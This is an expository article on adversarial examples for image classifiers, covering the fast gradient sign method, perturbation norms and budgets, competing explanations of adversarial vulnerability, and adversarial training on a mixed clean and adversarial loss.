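# Single-step adversarial examples and adversarial training on mixed clean and adversarial losses

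## Classifiers, small perturbations and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. In the usual case, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier misidentifies the object. Adversarial training, one of the main defences, adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts it among three classes of defence that have held up against strong attacks, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and takes a lot of computation.

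A single-step attack limits the computation needed to make adversarial examples by computing one gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input and moving the input once in the direction that raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and a training objective that adds a weighted loss on clean inputs to a weighted loss on attacked ones. Many models trained on single-step attacks later proved to resist few other attacks and failed against those that take several smaller steps.

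### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then picks the class with the highest probability.

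Training needs a single number that measures how wrong an output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it has no upper limit.

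This loss, L(θ, x, y), depends on the model's weights θ, the input x and the correct label y. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights against this gradient, one small batch of images at a time. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Moving the image along that gradient raises the loss. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network's layers in every training step, can compute either gradient, so one input gradient takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary training step.

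In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong class, and changes the input to lower the loss computed for that class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class.

The number of entries in the input gradient depends on the images, and most experiments in this field use four collections. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images for each. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural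 Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). It became a standard test through a yearly contest that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR image has 3,072, while a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has nearly 200,000.

### Norms, budgets and pixel scales

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most a small number ε, the perturbation budget. The assumption is that changes this small do not change the true class.

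Two distances matter here. Writing δ for the change x′ − x, they are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to ε. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance. An L2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation, and the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Distances under the two norms are not interchangeable. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. FGSM and most of the single-step work that followed it use L∞.

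Researchers generally don't think these norms capture human perception. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses both but does not say which is best, and leaves the search for a better measure to others. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They still defend it, because a model that fails inside such a small, well-defined region will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, although robustness within the region does not rule out failure elsewhere.

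The pixel scale causes more practical trouble than the choice of norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most programs divide it by 255 before passing it to the network, so the same budget can be written as 8 or as 8/255.

| Budget on the 0–255 scale | Same budget on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0078 |
| 4 | 0.0157 |
| 8 | 0.0314 |
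| 16 | 0.0627 |

Papers use both pixel scales. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) gives its L∞ budget as 4/255, which makes the scale clear. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) includes a sample of a complete robustness claim, with an accuracy, a norm, a budget of ε = 0.031 and the attacker's level of access, but the reader still has to infer that pixels run from 0 to 1. On the 0–255 scale, 0.031 would be a small fraction of one brightness level, which an ordinary image file could not store.

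Some budgets are on neither scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for MNIST on the 0–1 scale, 0.1 for a version of CIFAR-10 that they had preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, and 0.007 for ImageNet. They equate 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. One brightness level on a 0–1 scale would be 0.0039, so the conversion must have stretched the range. The three values are therefore in different units and can't be compared directly. The MNIST value is also large because the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change of that size.

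### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 against a multi-step attack, averaging its weights during training. Its clean accuracy was 82.36%. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, was 55.05% with ten steps and 54.17% with fifty. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the common test, was 50.49%.

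One model thus has several robust accuracies, and each is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where a given attack failed. The alternative is to prove a lower bound, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder in practice. Their paper also shows how loose an upper bound can be. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

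Some papers instead report an attack's success rate, often only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The two measures can give very different impressions. For Pan and Yao's network, a robust accuracy of about 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 39% over those images, because the model misclassified nearly 18% of all the images before the attack.

Random testing cannot replace an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault. Average behaviour is easy to estimate from a sample, but the worst case within a perturbation budget is usually impossible to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it by searching.

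The success of the search depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this full access, though definitions vary. NIST uses the term for an attacker with minimal knowledge, who may be able to query the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker who can only observe outputs. For Athalye and Carlini, a black-box attacker may well know which defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. Evaluations of defences normally assume a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. A model that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands weaker ones, but withstanding weaker attackers doesn't guarantee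 that it will withstand white-box ones.

A black-box attacker can train a substitute model and use its gradients to make adversarial images that may also fool the target model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) measures this transfer, for untargeted attacks, as the percentage of adversarial examples made for one model that a second model also misclassifies. Transfer attacks are useful for checking adversarial training because they do not rely on the defended model's own gradients, which can mislead.

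### The discovery of 2013 and its expensive search

Attacks on linear spam filters had been published by 2004. According to NIST, two groups independently found in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation could produce adversarial examples for a much wider range of models. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, support vector machines and simple neural networks, while Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

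Szegedy's group wanted the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label t, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. That constraint on the label is hard to handle directly. As Carlini and Wagner restate the method, the group solved an easier problem in its place:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + L(\theta, x', t)$$

The first term keeps the new image near the original, the second pushes it towards the wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attack fails if c is too large, because the image barely moves, and changes the image more than necessary if c is too small. The search therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find the one that gives the closest successful image. For each value, the group ran box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of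 the loss from recent gradients while keeping pixel values within their limits. Each iteration needs at least one forward and backward pass through the network, and the whole search produces only one adversarial image.

The search reliably found altered images that fooled the network, and on ImageNet these could be indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. More surprisingly, an image made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. This transfer made it hard to attribute the errors to chance features of a single training run.

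The group also tried to fix the problem by training a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, reported a year later that this had regularised the network "somewhat", meaning that it helped a little with unseen inputs. It had never been shown to beat dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, on a leading benchmark. They attributed this partly to the amount of computation L-BFGS needed, which made extensive experiments difficult. These early experiments treated adversarial examples largely as a way to improve ordinary test accuracy, and resistance to attack became the main measure only later.

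### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The general statement of adversarial training now in use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who took it from robust optimisation, a field they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small when every input has first moved to the worst point within the budget:

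$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is training. In practice the algorithm takes a batch of images, searches for a δ that raises the loss on each, and then computes the weight gradient at the altered images, as in ordinary training. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change within the budget can fool the model on it.

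That guarantee depends on finding the maximum. The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of its input, so a search can end where the loss is well below its maximum. Training then lowers the loss at the points the search reaches, and the measured adversarial loss can be lower than the true one. FGSM makes the crudest useful approximation, treating the loss as linear across the whole perturbation budget. PGD takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

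Szegedy's mixture does not quite fit the formula, which has no separate term for clean examples. The formula still limits the clean loss, because δ = 0 is always within the budget, so the exact maximum can never be lower than the clean loss. Adding a clean term changes the balance, because it rewards the model for reducing the loss on the original image further than minimizing the worst-case loss requires. With an imperfect attack, the bound can fail, since the altered image may have a lower loss than the original.

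A better inner search takes more computation, because each input gradient needs one forward and one backward pass in addition to the pair that updates the weights. A training step with a ten-step attack therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step, and one with a single-step attack takes about twice as much.

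## 2014: Generating an adversarial example with one gradient step

The fast gradient sign method came from a theory that has held up less well than the method itself. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. If so, an attacker does not need to search for an adversarial example, because simple algebra gives the most damaging small change to a linear function's input.

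### From a linear approximation to a formula

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ, the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss around x is

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker cannot affect L(θ, x, y), so only the sum matters. An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget:

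$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each gradient entry (+1, −1 or 0) and discards its size. A pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly, because changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change.

Under an L2 budget the pixels do compete. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and δ reaches that limit only when it points along the gradient, so the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε:

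$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_2$$

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls this version the "fast gradient method" (FGM). *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives a general solution for Lp norms from the same linear approximation, and both formulas are cases of it.

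For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, −0.1) and an L∞ budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1). An L2 perturbation of the same length, 0.141, changes them by about (0.141, −0.005), which barely affects the second pixel.

Comparing attacks under different norms requires converting between their perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), which applies FGSM to networks that choose actions, bases the conversion on a perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε. The L2 budget is the length of this perturbation, ε√d. The L1 budget is the sum of its absolute changes, εd, and the L1 attack uses it on the few inputs with the largest gradients.

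### The attack in steps

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the input to obtain g.
3. Replace each entry of g with its sign and multiply by ε.
4. Add the result to x.
5. Clip the new image to the valid range, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

The first two steps are one forward and one backward pass, and the rest takes almost no computation. The attack therefore needs no more computation than one iteration of the L-BFGS search.

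The 2014 formula has no clipping step. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used set of reference attacks, makes clipping optional. The choice matters most on MNIST, where the background of a digit is close to 0. Clipping cancels every downward step there, so an unclipped attack at ε = 0.25 is stronger than a clipped one with the same ε. The report's printed formula also omits the sign function, so implementing it literally gives a different attack.

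FGSM always uses the full perturbation budget, even when a smaller perturbation would have changed the classification. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest successful change. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) rates the attack as weak by modern standards but still highly effective against models without robust training.

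### How small changes add up

Goodfellow's group began with the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. A linear classifier can do so anyway. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so a perturbation δ changes the total by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If the attacker matches every δᵢ to the sign of its weight, all the contributions push the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total changes by

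$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows in proportion to n.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier for MNIST-sized images has 784 inputs, with weights that are all either +0.02 or −0.02, and gives the correct class a logit of 2. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this logit into a probability of 0.88. An attack with ε = 0.25 moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the logit, which reduces it by 784 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 3.92. The logit falls to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

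If every pixel instead changes by the same 0.25 in a direction chosen by coin toss, each pixel shifts the logit by 0.005 up or down, and most of these shifts cancel. The typical total is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which leaves the probability between about 0.87 and 0.89. The attack shifts the logit 28 times as much as this noise typically does, although the two perturbations are the same size under either norm. That factor is √n, so it grows with the number of inputs.

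The same reasoning applies to deep networks only if they are close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers had deliberately made them that way because near-linear networks are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers usually tune even sigmoid networks carefully, so that the units stay in the nearly straight middle of their S-shaped curve.

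As a check, the group moved one image of a 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The curves were made of nearly straight pieces, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This was evidence against an earlier suggestion from Szegedy's group that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space.

### The attack results

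For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, no perturbation within the L∞ limit raises the loss more than FGSM's does, because the loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixels. A model that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
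| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MP-DBM (generative) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Two of these rows are evidence against rival explanations of adversarial examples. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, though it should have if adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks. Even examples made to fool only one of the twelve gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. The MP-DBM, a generative model with 0.88% error on clean digits, also failed to resist the attack. Generative models learn the distribution of the images themselves, so it should have resisted if the problem were that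 classifiers never learn what real images look like.

The radial basis function (RBF) network gives the best support for the view that linearity causes adversarial examples. Its units respond strongly only near a stored point, and their response fades with distance. FGSM still made the network wrong more than half the time, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. Such units generalise poorly, though, and the group could not train deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack to a low error, even on the training set.

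These figures show that a linear approximation is good enough to fool undefended networks with large perturbations. They are weaker evidence about imperceptible changes, since a shift of 0.25 on MNIST is plainly visible. For ImageNet, the paper shows one altered image, at ε = 0.007, and gives no error rate.

### Why one network's examples fool another

Under the linear view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it reaches. Any large enough change that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient will cause a misclassification, so two networks with roughly similar gradients share many adversarial examples. To explain why networks also often agree on the wrong class, Goodfellow's group proposed that they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce.

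To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression and a shallow RBF network. On the images that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression predicted the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap comes from the models' different error rates. On images that both maxout and the other model misclassified, softmax regression agreed with maxout 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

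The linear model therefore matched the deep network better than the non-linear one did, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network's 54.3% is still far above the roughly 11% expected from uniform random guessing among the nine wrong digits. The group took this as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear. The result is equally consistent with all three models learning the same patterns in the data, whatever their internal form.

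### Boundary tilting

By 2016 the linear explanation was the accepted one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed it even for linear classifiers. Their first objection is that although the perturbation's effect, εmn, grows with the number of inputs, the signal from the image grows too, and the ratio between them stays the same. Giving the classifier in the worked example four times as many pixels of the same kind would raise the attack's effect from 3.92 to 15.68, but it would also raise the original logit from 2 to 8.

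They checked this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, had 2.7% error at both sizes. It misclassified 99% of the digits after an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

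The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison with noise. As resolution rises, the effect of random noise of a fixed size per pixel grows only with √n and so shrinks relative to the signal, while the effect of the attack grows in proportion to the signal. High dimension therefore explains why a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack, but not why such a small attack succeeds.

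Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to each pixel in the right half. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, an easily visible change of 0.5 per pixel. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 input dimensions, so linearity in high dimension is not sufficient for adversarial examples.

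Their own explanation is that the decision boundary is tilted. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can cut the sheet in the right place and still tilt so far that it runs close to the data on both sides. Tilting barely reduces accuracy if it happens along a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one calculation, the variance along the tilt direction was a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the classification of only 0.2% of the points.

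In their experiments, overfitting caused the tilt. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise. An SVM with regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not fit the noise images and stayed robust. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all of them. Its weights turned through 97% of a right angle, and barely visible speckled perturbations could fool it. These perturbations look much more like the ones that fool deep image networks than like the broad, visible smudges that fool a well-regularised linear model on MNIST.

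Boundary tilting thus explains which linear classifiers are fragile, a question that linearity leaves open. Its extension to deep networks was a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin admitted that they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Non-robust features

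If overfitting were the whole story, adversarial perturbations would contain nothing of use on new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that they do. For two classes labelled y = ±1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and compare two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

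where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. A feature is useful if the first quantity is clearly positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is useful but non-robust if the second is negative, meaning that an attacker can reverse the correlation without exceeding the budget. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, and a network has no reason to prefer the ones that people can see.

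In their main experiment, they ran a 100-step L2 attack with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 training images to make an ordinary network assign each one to a target class, then labelled each image with its target. A faintly perturbed image of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the labels looked wrong to a person. A fresh network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the clean, correctly labelled test set when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

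Some information from visible features might have leaked into the random version. A second version rules this out by giving all images of a class the same wrong target, so that relying on visible features leads to the wrong answer on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information about the target classes that also applies to new images.

This explains transfer more fully than the shared linear classifier. Networks trained on the same data learn similar non-robust features, whatever their architecture. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The idea also explains the RBF network's high agreement without assuming that the network is effectively linear.

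Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They built image sets containing only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier, then trained on each set with one supervised method and three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They scored each set by the accuracy it gave relative to the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. All the features came from a supervised model, which gave supervised learning an advantage, but the robust features still carried over well to the self-supervised methods.

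Non-robust features also don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer and that a new network can't learn to classify from. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, and other causes may add to the problem.

### Superposition

Both rivals describe the data or the boundary and leave open how a network stores its features. Two papers from 2025 look there. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the value that the network reads for feature j is

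$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

On natural images, few features are active at once, so their combined effect stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, each with the sign that pushes the model toward an error. These small effects add up across features just as the pixel changes add up to εmn.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial problems where they could calculate the true class after any perturbation. Their main network was entirely linear. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, a multi-step attack found perturbations that closely matched those predicted from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The network was linear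 in both cases, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

Attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the training data allowed different arrangements to 98% when correlations in the data made the arrangements nearly identical.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Stevinson's group presents superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

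Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training on an equal mix of clean and single-step adversarial losses reduced both. For ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could break its activations down into separate features. This worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so it remains unknown how much of such a network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

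### What remains of the linear explanation

The original claim that linear behaviour in high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples is wrong as stated. The black-and-white images and the uncompressed linear network are counterexamples. Making networks less linear has not reliably helped, as Ilyas and colleagues note, and some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails. Stevinson and colleagues give linearity a smaller role, in which it lets an attacker find harmful directions from a gradient, while the arrangement of the features determines which directions are harmful.

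In the last group of layers of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted about 126 active features on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. This suggests that FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the original image, missed most of what PGD exploited by recomputing the gradient at each step. FGSM depends on the loss staying close to linear from the original image to the edge of the perturbation budget. The loss was close enough to linear in the networks of 2014, but this depends on a network's weights, so training can change it.

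## 2014–2015: Training on a weighted sum of clean and adversarial losses

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast attack largely so that they could train on the adversarial examples it produced. Their first aim was to reduce errors on clean images, and the only training result in their abstract is a lower test error on MNIST. They treated adversarial examples as a regulariser to use alongside dropout, and FGSM made it practical to generate enough of them.

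### The objective and one training step

Their training loss is a weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM attack:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The clean weight α was 0.5 in all their experiments. This first guess worked well enough that they did not search for a better value.

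One training step on a batch of images goes as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the network and compute their loss.
2. Backpropagate this loss to the weights and to the pixels, which gives the clean weight gradient and the input gradient g.
3. Add ε sign(g) to the images and keep their labels.
4. Run the altered images through the network and backpropagate their loss to the weights.
5. Add the two weight gradients, multiplied by α and 1 − α, and move the weights against the total.

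The attack uses the current weights, so the network is trained on new adversarial examples at every step. The clean term adds almost no computation, because the attack already processes the clean images.

### Why training ignores the attacker's reaction

Step 4 treats the altered image x′ as a fixed set of pixels, although x′ depends on the weights through the attack. The full derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to one weight w has two parts:

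$$\frac{d}{dw} L(\theta, x', y) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{dx'_i}{dw}$$

The sum describes how the attack would change if the weight changed. For FGSM it is zero almost everywhere, because the sign function is flat except at zero, where it has no derivative. A tiny change in a weight therefore leaves nonzero signs unchanged. A larger change can flip many signs at once, but the gradient does not reflect this, so training cannot account for how the attack will change as the weights are updated.

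Goodfellow's group also tried attacks that have a useful derivative, such as adding the rescaled gradient without taking its sign. These regularised the network much less, perhaps because the examples were easier. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) similarly found that training with a different attack worked better when they ignored the derivative of the perturbation, because it was so erratic.

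There is also a theoretical reason to leave out the second part. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that it vanishes almost everywhere if x′ is the exact worst point within the budget. The budget doesn't depend on the weights, so as the weights change, the worst point can only move along the edge of the allowed region, and at the maximum the loss has no slope in that direction. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, incorrectly argued that the second part is generally not zero when the attack uses its whole budget. In a deep network, however, FGSM seldom finds the exact worst point, so the proof only approximately justifies leaving it out.

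### Logistic regression and weight decay

For logistic regression FGSM does find the worst point, and the adversarial loss has a simple formula. With labels y = ±1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. The loss is ζ(−margin), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). As in the earlier linear example, FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm ‖w‖₁:

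$$L_{\text{adv}} = \zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

The 2014 paper prints this formula with ε‖w‖₁ also multiplied by y, which gives the penalty the wrong sign for one of the two classes. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use a more general version in which, for a linear classifier and any decreasing convex loss, the worst attack subtracts ε times a norm of the weights from the margin. The norm depends on the type of attack.

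The formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay adds its penalty outside ζ, so the penalty's effect on the weights doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside ζ, where its effect depends on the margin. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92. The adversarial loss rises with this quantity at a rate of 0.87 for an image with a margin of 2, and 0.002 for one with a margin of 10. The penalty therefore nearly disappears once the model classifies the images confidently enough. It persists if the model is too simple to reach such margins, and adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

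Huang's group found a case where adversarial training is a weaker regulariser than weight decay. If a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no best weights, because scaling them up always lowers the loss. Adversarial training guarantees finite weights if the gap between the classes is narrower than twice the perturbation budget. If the gap is wider, the weights can still grow without limit, which weight decay would prevent.

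With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the possible damage even more. It penalises the weights of every class as if an attacker could do maximum damage to all of them at once, which a single perturbation can rarely do. On MNIST, Goodfellow's group got good results from adversarial training of a maxout network at ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularising benefit.

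### The mixed loss as a gradient penalty

A deep network has no such exact formula, but the linear approximation behind FGSM gives an estimate. It predicts that the attack raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Putting this into the mixed loss gives

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx \alpha L + (1-\alpha)\big(L + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1\big) = L + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

To first order, training on the mixed loss means training on clean images with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved the equal-weight case for any norm in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). An L∞ attack gives a penalty of ε/2 times the gradient's L1 norm, and an L2 attack gives ε/2 times its L2 norm. The L2 version is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation.

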